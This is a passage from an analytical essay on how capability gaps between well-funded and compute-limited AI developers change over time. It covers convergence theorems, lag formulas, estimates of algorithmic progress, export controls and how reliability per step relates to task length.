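These gaps in loss can be interpreted by how much text it takes to tell the two models apart. Gundlach and colleagues imagine an ideal observer who reads a text, sees the probabilities that both models gave each token, and has to decide, with a 5% chance of error, which model predicts better. The number of tokens this observer needs is about 2.65 divided by the gap. That is 13 tokens at the peak and 30 in year 10. After 20 years of convergence, the observer still needs only 220 tokens, about one long paragraph. An ordinary reader would need many more.

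Gundlach and colleagues checked the training model against real data, but the results were inconclusive. They lacked compute figures, so they used the number of parameters as a rough substitute. The gap between small models and the best ones seemed constant or growing. This doesn't contradict the training model, which predicts that the gap for models with 7 billion parameters will peak around 2027, but it doesn't confirm the later decline either.

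### The governance window

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the years around the peak may be a "governance window", when a few large organisations can train much better models than everyone else. Regulators can then concentrate on those organisations, and trusted developers can gain experience with powerful models and work out safety procedures before such models are widespread. If these benefits are large enough, a safety-minded organisation might do good by investing faster, since it would have longer to study capable systems before others had them. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that a small group could use the same years to accumulate power.

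The length of the window depends on the exponent and on what counts as a big advantage. If a big advantage means at least half the peak gap, the window lasts about eight and a half years with the paper's parameters and 23 years with the older exponent. For a $1,000 budget, the shorter window ends around 2026.

After that, rules based on training compute become less effective. Gundlach and colleagues cite thresholds of 10^26 FLOP in the United States and 10^25 in the European Union. In their model, the leader's run in year 10 uses about 10^27 FLOP, well above both. By year 20, the follower's $1,000 run reaches a lower loss than the leader's year-10 run did, using only about 8 × 10^22 FLOP. A regulator would have to monitor very small training runs, or control data, algorithms and research findings instead.

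### Which measures converge

The formula above applies only to loss. Fogelson and colleagues, a group that includes all three authors of the first paper, asked which other measures of capability behave the same way. They consider any score P(C) that rises smoothly with effective compute, or at least never falls. The follower's effective compute is a^t·C0 and the leader's is b^t·C0, where b is larger than a and both are larger than 1. They call the measure "meek" if

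P(b^t·C0) − P(a^t·C0) → 0 as t → ∞

for every such a and b and every starting point. Otherwise they call it "mighty". On a mighty measure the gap might grow forever, but it might also settle at a constant.

Every bounded measure is meek, meaning that the gap between the leader's and the follower's scores shrinks towards zero. Both developers' compute grows without limit, so both scores approach the same ceiling, however much faster the leader's compute grows. This requires the follower to keep improving on the same curve as the leader. If secret data or methods gave the leader's curve a higher ceiling, the gap would not close.

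A measure without a ceiling can also converge, but only if it rises extremely slowly. The logarithms of the two developers' compute are

t·ln b + ln C0 and t·ln a + ln C0.

The difference between the logarithms of the two budgets is t·ln(b/a), which grows by the same amount every year, so one logarithm is not enough to close the gap. But their ratio approaches a constant, ln b / ln a, because the starting budgets matter less over time. Taking the logarithm again turns this ratio into a constant difference, ln(ln b / ln a), which is 0.66 when b = 14 and a = 3.92.

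So the gap settles at a fixed size on the measure log log C, which is the boundary case. Fogelson and colleagues prove that an unbounded measure P(C) is meek if and only if P(C) / log log C goes to zero, provided that the slope of P(C) against log log C eventually only rises or only falls.

| Score as a function of effective compute | Gap in the long run |
|---|---|
| −C^(-0.155) | shrinks to zero |
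| square root of log log C | shrinks to zero, very slowly |
| log log C | settles at 0.66 |
| log10 C | grows by 0.55 a year |
| C^0.3 | grows about 2.2-fold a year |

The proviso rules out curves shaped like staircases. A score could rise one point at a time, with the steps so far apart that on average it grows more slowly than log log C. Whenever the leader has reached a step and the follower has not, the gap is a full point, however late this happens.

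Increasing compute ten-million-fold, from 10^20 to 10^27 FLOP, raises log log C only from 3.83 to 4.13. For a follower on a fixed budget to catch up on a measure without a ceiling, the measure has to grow even more slowly than log log C. A later section covers which real measures have ceilings and which of them matter.

This classification does not require compute to grow exponentially. Fogelson and colleagues show that the same measures converge if the two developers' compute grows as different powers of time, such as t^2 and t^3. The proof replaces time with its logarithm, which also shows that convergence takes far longer than under exponential growth.

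### Fixed ratio and fixed budget compared

On a measure that rises in a straight line with log compute, a constant tenfold shortfall costs a constant number of points. Yet log C is on the mighty side of the theorem, so a follower on a fixed budget falls behind on it without limit. Both results come from the same formula. If a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth k points, the gap is

G = k·log10(compute ratio).

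If the ratio grows 3.57-fold a year, the gap grows by 0.55k every year.

At the estimated 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, a follower that always has a tenth of the leader's compute stays 9 points behind. A follower on a fixed budget falls another 5 points behind each year, because shared progress raises its score by about 5 points a year while the leader gains about 10. In about five years, it falls behind by the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the real frontier has risen even faster, by 14 ECI points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024.

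Loss behaves differently because its curve flattens as compute grows. If the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's stays fixed, the gap in loss shrinks from the start. If the ratio grows, the developers also move further apart along the curve, which widens the gap, and it takes years for the flattening to outweigh this effect.

### Widening before convergence

The theorems describe what happens eventually, but not how long it takes. If two developers start level and one pulls ahead on a bounded measure, the gap has to grow before it can shrink. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's time horizon. They assume that leader and follower were level when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, that the leader's time horizon doubles every seven months, and that the follower moves along the same trend at 55% of the speed. They then estimate how often each would succeed at tasks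 of a fixed length.

Their published constants give these results:

| Length of task | Largest gap in success rate | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 10 percentage points | around the start of 2025 |
| 1 hour | 34 points | late 2026 |
| 4 hours | 47 points | around the start of 2028 |

All three success rates have a ceiling of 100%, so all three gaps eventually close. But on four-hour tasks the follower remains at least 5 points behind until about 2034. Fogelson and colleagues describe the curves as stylised estimates, not forecasts. Still, the pattern that the gap peaks later and higher on harder tasks is probably robust. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that when a task requires several correct exam answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasts longer as the number of answers grows.

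For a policymaker or a competitor, ten years of a widening gap may matter more than what happens afterwards. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that if a bounded measure is the right one, restricting a rival's compute only delays its progress, but a delay of several years may be all the restriction was meant to achieve.

### Whether the assumptions hold

The loss model assumes a fixed body of text, but reinforcement learning and data generated by models change what there is to learn. If leaders keep moving to harder tasks, a follower could converge on every old task and always be behind on the newest. Small differences in loss can also correspond to large differences in ability. For example, a language model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict the tokens that depend on them, but doing so lowers its loss only slightly because those tokens are a very small share of a large body of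 text. Gundlach and colleagues accept both points and add that in competitive games a player with exponentially growing compute might keep extending its lead, at least until both players approach perfect play.

The follower's budget is fixed, so it improves only through hardware and methods that others develop. The assumed 2.8-fold yearly improvement in methods is very uncertain. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment close to the follower's scale. The researchers trained models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Efficiency improved only 1.57-fold a year, mostly because of better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a much higher best guess of about tenfold a year, including later training stages, with an 80% interval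 from 2 to 50.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Time of peak | Leader's spending relative to follower's | Peak gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 4.9 years | 495 times | 0.29 |
| 2.8-fold | 3.3 years | 70 times | 0.20 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 13 times | 0.12 |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, gives an even higher estimate. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the models that needed the least compute to reach each level of capability between 2023 and 2025, and finds that the compute required fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. This kind of progress matters most to a follower, but it includes the work of well-funded companies, and a developer with $1,000 might not be able to reproduce it.

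The table also assumes that both developers improve at the same rate. If the leader's methods improved 2.8-fold a year and the follower's only 1.57-fold, the gap in year 10 would be 0.24 instead of 0.09. Some evidence supports such a difference. Mertens and colleagues found that below the frontier, companies' private technology contributed as much to efficiency as shared advances did. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) concluded that some of the most important methods save far more compute in large runs than in small ones. Both findings are consistent with the theorems, which allow the follower to improve at any steady exponential rate, but the gap could take a long time to shrink. With hardware progress alone, the follower's reducible loss would take 13 years to halve.

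Recent figures are close to the paper's. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the largest training runs is rising 3.5-fold a year, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips is rising 1.49-fold a year. Spending can't keep growing this fast through the later rows of the first table, where the leader's budget reaches $113 trillion, about as much as the world now produces in a year.

The limits may come much sooner. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), leading companies have grown their compute about fourfold a year partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. If Anthropic and OpenAI together have 20% of the total and grow fourfold a year while the total grows threefold, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, fourfold growth would require investment in chips and data centres to more than double every year, starting from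 perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. OpenAI's spending projections, which Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, imply that its compute growth will slow from about 2028.

Slower growth in the leader's budget would help followers. Once the two budgets grow at the same rate, the compute ratio stays constant and the fixed-ratio case applies again.

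Few serious competitors keep their spending fixed while the leader's grows. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at Chinese companies and developers of open-weight models, many of which have about a tenth of the leading companies' compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The newsletter tentatively concludes that the overall ratio has not changed much over time, although the ratio for individual training runs has grown somewhat, and that export controls and the American data-centre boom could widen the gap over the next few years.

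These companies fall between the fixed-ratio case and the fixed-budget one. Suppose a follower doubles its spending every year while the leader's grows 3.57-fold. The gap in loss peaks when the leader has five times the follower's compute, so for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, the gap is already shrinking. On the ECI, however, the same follower would fall about 2 points further behind every year.

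## How many months a compute shortfall costs

A follower's time lag is how long after the leader it reaches the same score. If both developers' effective compute grows at the same rate, the lag depends only on that rate and the ratio of their compute, not on the shape of the capability curve. In that respect, the lag is easier to calculate than the gap in capability.

### The formula

Suppose both developers' effective compute grows G-fold a year, and the leader has R times as much as the follower. If the leader has E today, the follower has E/R, and after t years it has E·G^t/R. It reaches the leader's present level when G^t = R, which happens after

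t = ln R / ln G years.

The formula assumes that both developers have the same methods at the same date, and that more effective compute always brings a higher score. It assumes nothing about diminishing returns, because the follower gets the same score that the leader got with the same effective compute, whether the curve relating compute to score is straight, flattening or steepening.

Gundlach and colleagues use figures in which training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve 2.8-fold, so G is 14. A tenfold shortfall then puts a developer ln 10 / ln 14 = 0.87 years behind, or about 10 months. Other recent figures give similar lags. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5-fold from hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and 3-fold from algorithms, and rounds the result down to 10, which makes the lag exactly a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the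 growth of training compute at fivefold a year and the gain in algorithmic efficiency at 2-fold to 6-fold, which implies a lag of 8 to 12 months.

| Compute ratio | Lag at G = 14 | Lag at G = 10 | Lag at G = 5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 4 months | 5 months |
| 10 | 10 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| 100 | 21 months | 24 months | 32 months |
| 1,000 | 31 months | 36 months | 48 months |

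### Why a slowdown lengthens the lag

The last column shows what happens if training compute only doubles each year while methods still improve 2.8-fold. Some slowdown is likely. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Leading developers can increase their computing power faster than that only by taking a larger share of the chips.

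In such a slowdown, the lag for a tenfold shortfall rises from 10 months to 16, but the follower still has a tenth of the leader's compute. If a tenfold increase in compute adds about 9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the follower trails by 9 points both before and after the slowdown. The lag grows because the leader takes 16 months rather than 10 to gain those points. On a measure that flattens as compute grows, such as loss, the gap shrinks while the lag gets longer.

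A longer lag is therefore poor evidence that a follower is losing ground in capability, since the leader may have slowed down. A lag can also shorten because the leader has sped up. If the leader gains 14 points a year, as Epoch AI estimates for the period since September 2024, a 9-point gap is a lag of less than 8 months. After a sudden slowdown by the leader, the lag takes 16 months to reach its new length, because the follower first passes through levels that the leader crossed at the old speed.

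### Slower followers and leaders that stop

If the leader's and follower's compute grow at different rates, the formula uses the follower's rate, because the lag is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. On a fixed budget, a follower's effective compute grows only 3.92-fold a year. If it has a tenth of the leader's compute, it needs 20 months to reach that level. Because the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's keeps rising, each further year adds about 11 months to the lag.

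In the loss model of the previous section, the follower falls further behind the leader in time even as the gap between their losses shrinks. The leader's reducible loss falls to 0.014 in year 10. The follower matches that nine years later, by which time the two models differ very little in loss.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) distinguishes a follower's calendar lag from its catch-up time, which is how long a leader could halt before the follower drew level. In Gan's model, the follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the follower approaches a halted leader. In the main example, a follower that starts six months behind and initially owes 81% of its progress to diffusion needs 12 months to catch up.

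These numbers come from a scenario, not measurements, but the simple formula supports the same conclusion. If all of a follower's better methods came from the leader, a halt would leave it with only the fivefold yearly growth in its own compute. A tenfold shortfall would then take 17 months to make up instead of 10.

Gan also considers an agreement under which both sides stop improving their models while their stocks of chips keep growing. The capability gap stays fixed during the pause, but the longer the pause lasts, the faster a follower that broke the agreement could catch up. Catching up would take 12 months if the follower broke the agreement at the start, 8.6 months if it did so after a year, and 5.7 months if it did so after two years.

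### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The least certain part of G is how fast better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability. The figure of 2.8-fold a year matches the result in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. The paper used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. The 90% interval ran from 2 to 22 months, or from 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year. The data cover only pretraining and end before the first reasoning models, so the estimate is now mainly of historical interest.

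The Rosetta Stone paper, which had the same lead author, also estimated how fast methods improve. In its formula K = k·ln C + b, C is compute and b is the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues found that b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. With k at 0.168, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute to raise K by the same amount without better methods. Better methods therefore reduced the compute needed to reach a given K about 6-fold a year.

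Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it change the estimate a great deal. The slope from the Llama 2 models gives 4-fold a year, and the slope from Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. With statistical error included, the range is 1-fold to 50-fold. When Ho and colleagues instead followed the models with the best methods at each date, whether or not these had the highest scores, the central estimate rose to 9-fold.

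The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's much higher estimate, from December 2025, applies only to catching up. The institute fitted a separate trend for each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks and found rates from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The median was 16-fold, and a weighted average of 57-fold was the source of the headline figure of 60. After taking other evidence into account, the institute estimated an overall rate of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

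Two Alibaba models show how such rates can arise. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute. That is equivalent to a reduction in training compute of about 40-fold a year, although the newer model writes far more text before it answers.

The table applies the lag formula to a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute. In the last column, neither developer's compute grows.

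| Source of estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Interval | Lag if compute grows fivefold a year | Lag if compute is flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 10 months | 27 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 8 months | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 7 months | 12 months |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2 to 200 | 5 to 6 months | 7 to 10 months |

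Estimates of how much training methods improve each year differ by a factor of twenty. For a developer whose compute is growing fast, using the highest estimate instead of the lowest only halves the lag. For one whose compute is flat, it cuts the lag from more than two years to about seven months.

### Why pioneers and followers get different numbers

Much of the disagreement arises because algorithmic progress means different things for pioneers and followers. For pioneers, it means how much further a given amount of compute would push the frontier, while for followers it means how much less compute they need to reach a level somebody has already reached. Followers know that the level is attainable, and they can train on the outputs of the model that reached it first. Epoch AI notes that such training reduces the compute needed for known capabilities but doesn't let a developer reach higher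 ones with the same compute.

Data collected by Mertens and colleagues show that advances shared across the industry improved compute efficiency 7.5-fold between October 2022 and March 2025, or about 2.3-fold a year. In the same data, the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000-fold over that period, or about 40-fold a year. The larger figure also includes individual developers' private methods and improvements specific to single models, and a typical follower can't count on having all of these.

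Critics argued that the 60-fold figure depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods. Almost any later model looks efficient compared with them. When the institute excluded both models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic who had raised the point withdrew it, but still thought the method was unreliable because the individual rates varied so much.

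A trend line fitted to very few models can give implausible results. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a full year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

Other problems would also make catch-up look faster than it is. Developers may have tuned newer models to the benchmarks. Reasoning models raise their scores by using more compute for each answer, which training compute doesn't include. OpenAI's o1 may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but the analysis excluded o1 because it had no good estimate of o1's compute.

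Still, the two sides' forecasts were closer than one might expect from their argument. For the year to September 2026, the institute forecast a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to match the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and the critic forecast a fall of about 13-fold.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives a more sceptical account. It estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by less than 10-fold since 2018, excluding the Transformer and one correction to how developers balanced model size against data. It attributes most of the remaining savings to better data, distillation and methods whose advantage grows with scale.

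As a check, the essay uses nanochat, a small model that costs about $73 to train and matches GPT-2, which cost roughly $43,000 seven years earlier. Cheaper hardware accounts for perhaps 6-fold of this 600-fold saving. The remaining 100-fold is equivalent to a 1.9-fold saving each year. But the example is weak evidence about recent progress, because GPT-2 is very weak by current standards and most of those seven years came before developers spent billions of dollars on training data.

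Work published later in 2026 has not settled the matter. In August, *The Closing Window* (2026) still gave a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) found that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023 across five benchmarks. But this is the cost of running models, which also falls when chips become cheaper or sellers cut their margins. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that better algorithms alone cut this cost 3.2-fold a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8) for open-weight models on one science exam.

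A single rate for everyone may be wrong, because some methods save more compute in larger runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a method improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and 4-fold at 10^25. If the gain grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, a leader at 10^25 FLOP gets a 4-fold gain, while a follower with a tenth of the compute gets 3.1-fold. The follower then has about a thirteenth of the leader's effective compute instead of a tenth. At G = 14, that difference adds only about a month to the lag, but several such methods would add more.

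### Access and performance effects

Better methods and cheaper hardware help leaders and followers at the same time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget, including the largest, buys more performance.

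They illustrate this with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, all with constant budgets and the same access to improvements. At first none of them can train a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches X first, then the company and finally the individual. By the time the company reaches X, the large investor can train a considerably better model.

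The lag formula gives the timing of this sequence. With constant budgets, effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year at the rates used earlier. A company with a tenth of the leader's budget gets X 20 months after the leader, and an individual with $1,000, compared with the leader's $1 billion, gets it after about ten years. The growth rate is in line with an older example from Pilz and colleagues, in which the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell nearly 4-fold a year, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

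Dangerous capabilities should spread in the same order. If designing biological weapons or finding software vulnerabilities takes a high level of general performance, the developers with the most compute will usually reach these capabilities first. Pilz and colleagues therefore see a temporary window for oversight, as Gundlach and colleagues do. During the lag, a leader can test its models, warn governments, and use its better models to build defences, for example by finding and fixing vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them.

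Some of that time may go to waste. Developers do not always discover what their models can do before release, and in fields such as biotechnology a better model may not be enough to defend against a weaker one. Some specialised models also need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 used.

### What a compute restriction buys in time

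Governments can try to lengthen a rival's lag by restricting its access to chips, as the United States has done with export controls on China since 2022. If a restriction cuts a rival's training compute tenfold but leaves its growth rate unchanged, it adds the same delay wherever the rival started, because ln(10R) = ln 10 + ln R. At G = 14, that delay is about 10 months, and a hundredfold cut adds 21 months. If catch-up progress runs at 60-fold a year, the delays are 5 and 10 months.

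The compute ratio that matters is between individual training projects, so national totals can be misleading. In 2025, AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that the United States had five times as much advanced computing capacity as China, which would give a lag of 7 months at G = 14. But American chips are spread over many companies. The forecast assumed that China would gather 10% of the world's capacity into one national project, while the leading American project would have 15% to 20%. For a ratio of 1.5 to 2, the formula gives a lag of only 2 or 3 months, slightly less than the forecast's 3 to 6 months.

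Estimates of the national ratio also vary with what analysts count. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated that the United States would have about three times as many AI chips as China at the end of 2025, and a larger advantage in computing power. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, compares manufacturers. It projects that, even on assumptions generous to Huawei, the total computing power of Huawei's output will fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. If Chinese and American developers' compute differed by the same ratios, the lag would grow from 14 months to 18. The true effect should be smaller, because Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips.

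A restriction that slows the growth of a rival's compute has a larger effect than a one-time cut. If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and the rival's only doubles, the rival falls another 6 months behind every year. If the rival's compute doesn't grow, the rival falls another 19 months behind each year. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) suggests that export controls may matter more as training runs get bigger. To match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, a Chinese developer might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which would use more energy and make the engineering harder.

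Even a complete freeze on a rival's compute would not permanently limit its capability as long as the rival kept getting better methods. *The Closing Window* likewise concludes that limits on the size of training runs would not hold permanently, since they would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model.

A rough calculation gives the time until a single chip might match a large training run. A chip that sustains 10^14 operations a second performs about 3 × 10^21 in a year, and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,000 times as many. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls 3-fold a year, the same chip could train one in a year after nine and a half years of progress. At 10-fold a year, the wait would be four and a half years, and at 60-fold, two and a half. But nobody has observed rates this high over so large a range of compute,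 and some capabilities might depend on methods that work only in large runs, in which case a single chip could never train a model that has them.

Supporters of restrictions may still want even a short delay. The AI Futures Project expected the decisive period of AI development to fall in 2027 and 2028, when China would still depend partly on smuggled chips. A lead of a few months could then determine who controls the most powerful systems. If that period came in the 2030s instead, the project thought China would be in a strong position because it might be making enough of its own chips by then. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, credits export controls with protecting the American lead in compute, though it concedes that Chinese models are not far behind in intelligence.

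RAND argues that having more total compute to run AI is a greater advantage than having better models, and that the focus on keeping China from matching American models overlooks this. A rival that matches the leader's model ten months later but has a tenth of the chips can run only about a tenth as many copies of it.

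## Why the gap shrinks on some measures of capability and grows on others

A follower's time lag is the same on any two measures that rank models in the same order, but its capability gap can differ. According to the convergence theorems described earlier, a follower on a fixed budget eventually catches up on every measure with a ceiling but never catches up on most measures without one. Fogelson and colleagues show that many measures with a ceiling have a closely related measure without one, and both can be calculated from the same test results. The gap between leader and follower can therefore shrink on one measure while growing on the other.

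### Accuracy and nines of reliability

Suppose the leader's model answers 99% of questions correctly and the follower's answers 98%. Their scores differ by one percentage point, but the follower's model makes twice as many errors. Engineers count reliability in "nines", so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. If ε is the error rate, the number of nines is log10(1/ε), which grows without limit as accuracy approaches its maximum of 100%.

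The scaling law shows how nines depend on compute. If an answer needs T correct tokens in a row and the model's reducible loss is R, the chance of a correct answer is roughly e^(-RT), as explained earlier. When errors are rare, the error rate is therefore about RT. Since R = A·C^(-α),

log10(1/ε) ≈ α·log10 C − log10(AT).

If the error rate falls as a power of training compute, the number of nines in a model's accuracy (two for 99%, three for 99.9%) rises in a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic axis for compute. With an exponent of 0.155, halving the error rate takes about 88 times as much compute, and each further nine takes about 2.8 million times as much. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute makes 1.43 times as many errors as the leader, however good both models become. If the follower's budget is fixed, the ratio of its errors to the leader's grows by about 22% a year.

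The table applies this to the follower with $1,000 in the loss model, for answers that are five tokens long.

| Year | Leader's accuracy | Follower's accuracy | Gap | Follower's error rate relative to leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.1% | 60.0% | 33 points | 6 times |
| 15 | 99.1% | 83.7% | 15 points | 18 times |
| 20 | 99.9% | 94.0% | 6 points | 50 times |

For a user with a fixed number of questions, the gap in accuracy measures the leader's advantage better than the ratio of error rates, because the follower's model makes fewer and fewer extra errors. The ratio matters if people give better models more work. For example, a company might automate a process only if it expects less than one failure a year. A model with a fiftieth of the error rate would let it automate a process fifty times as large.

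### Win rates and playing strength

Chess organisations rate players with the Elo system, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points, counting a draw as half. An Elo rating is the logarithm of another measure, Bradley-Terry strength, on a stretched and shifted scale. If two players have strengths a and b, the first wins with probability

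a / (a + b),

as if each player held a number of lottery tickets equal to their strength and a single draw decided the game. Ten times the strength adds 400 Elo points.

In the research that Fogelson and colleagues review on Hex, Connect Four, chess and other games, Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so strength rises as a power of compute. Suppose ten times the compute adds 200 Elo points and the human champion is rated 2,800. The table compares a leader with a follower that has a tenth of its compute, before and after both increase their compute a hundredfold.

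| | Before (ratings 3,400 and 3,200) | After (ratings 3,800 and 3,600) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's score against the champion | 96.9% | 99.7% |
| Follower's score against the champion | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| Gap in that score | 6 points | 0.7 points |
| Gap in Elo | 200 | 200 |
| Gap in strength (champion = 1) | 22 | 216 |
| Leader's score against the follower | 76% | 76% |

The champion can hardly tell the two programs apart any more, but the follower still loses to the leader as often as before.

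A measure can level off in practice even if its definition sets no maximum. Fogelson and colleagues cite experiments with board games in which Elo stopped rising as programs were given more compute to choose their moves. The theorems apply to how a score actually changes as compute grows, so nobody can tell from the units alone whether a gap will close.

### From errors per step to length of task

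Many jobs consist of a long series of steps, and one mistake can spoil the result. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step. Suppose that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. It then completes a task of n steps with probability (1 − ε)^n. To find the task length at a required success rate q, set this equal to q and solve for n:

n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln q / ε.

The approximation works because ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε when ε is small. Task length is inversely proportional to the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the task length.

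| | 99% reliable per step | 99.5% reliable per step |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 10-step tasks | 90% | 95% |
| Success on 100-step tasks | 37% | 61% |
| Task length at 50% success | 69 steps | 138 steps |
| Task length at 80% success | 22 steps | 44 steps |

If errors per step fall in proportion to reducible loss, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can always complete tasks about 70% as long as the leader can. When the leader makes an error on 1% of steps, it completes 69-step tasks half the time, and the follower completes 48-step tasks at the same rate. When the leader's error rate falls to 0.1%, those lengths rise to 693 steps for the leader and 485 for the follower. The gap in reliability per step shrinks from 0.43 percentage points to 0.04, while the gap in task length grows from 21 steps to 208.

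*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to argue that short tests can make fast progress look slow. A model that gets each step right 91.7% of the time can complete an 8-step task with 50% success. To reach the same success rate on 16 steps, it needs 95.8% accuracy per step, then 97.9% for 32 steps, 98.9% for 64 and 99.5% for 128. Each doubling of task length requires about half as large a gain in accuracy as the one before.

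They also tested how long real models can keep carrying out a task. Each model received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model got one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so the model's failures came from carrying out the steps.

Sinha and colleagues ran this test on seven open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, which implies an average accuracy of about 95% per step. Larger models lasted more turns, and the benefit of size did not seem to diminish, although three or four sizes per family are too few to establish a scaling law.

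The models did worse than their accuracy on the first step would suggest because their error rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors it contained, the more often the models were wrong at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a correct history but still got worse after a flawed one. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not have this problem. The assumption of a constant error rate is therefore too optimistic for models that answer immediately, and closer to the truth for reasoning models.

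Another test measured how many additions leading models could do in a single turn and still get the right total at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, these correspond to accuracies per step of 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points in accuracy per step became an 18-fold difference in the number of additions. The models came from companies with different methods, so the test does not show how much of this difference was due to compute. In the test with many turns, Sinha and colleagues counted a run as failed after its first mistake, even if the model later corrected it, so the results may understate how well models do in work where errors are easy to undo.

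### How task length rises with compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* tests whether METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, rises as a power of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where training methods hardly vary. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. They also tested the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

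On a chart with two logarithmic axes, a power law appears as a straight line. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a line to each combination of model family and benchmark, using the same slope for all of them. That slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination, across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute. Meta had trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same amount of text, so the ratio of model size to data differed between models. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%.

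The slope of time horizon against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, was about 0.45. Doubling the time horizon therefore takes about 4.6 times as much compute, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can complete tasks only 35% as long as the leader can. The corresponding figure from the loss exponent was 70%. Perhaps the errors that make models fail long tasks become rarer with scale much faster than errors in predicting text do.

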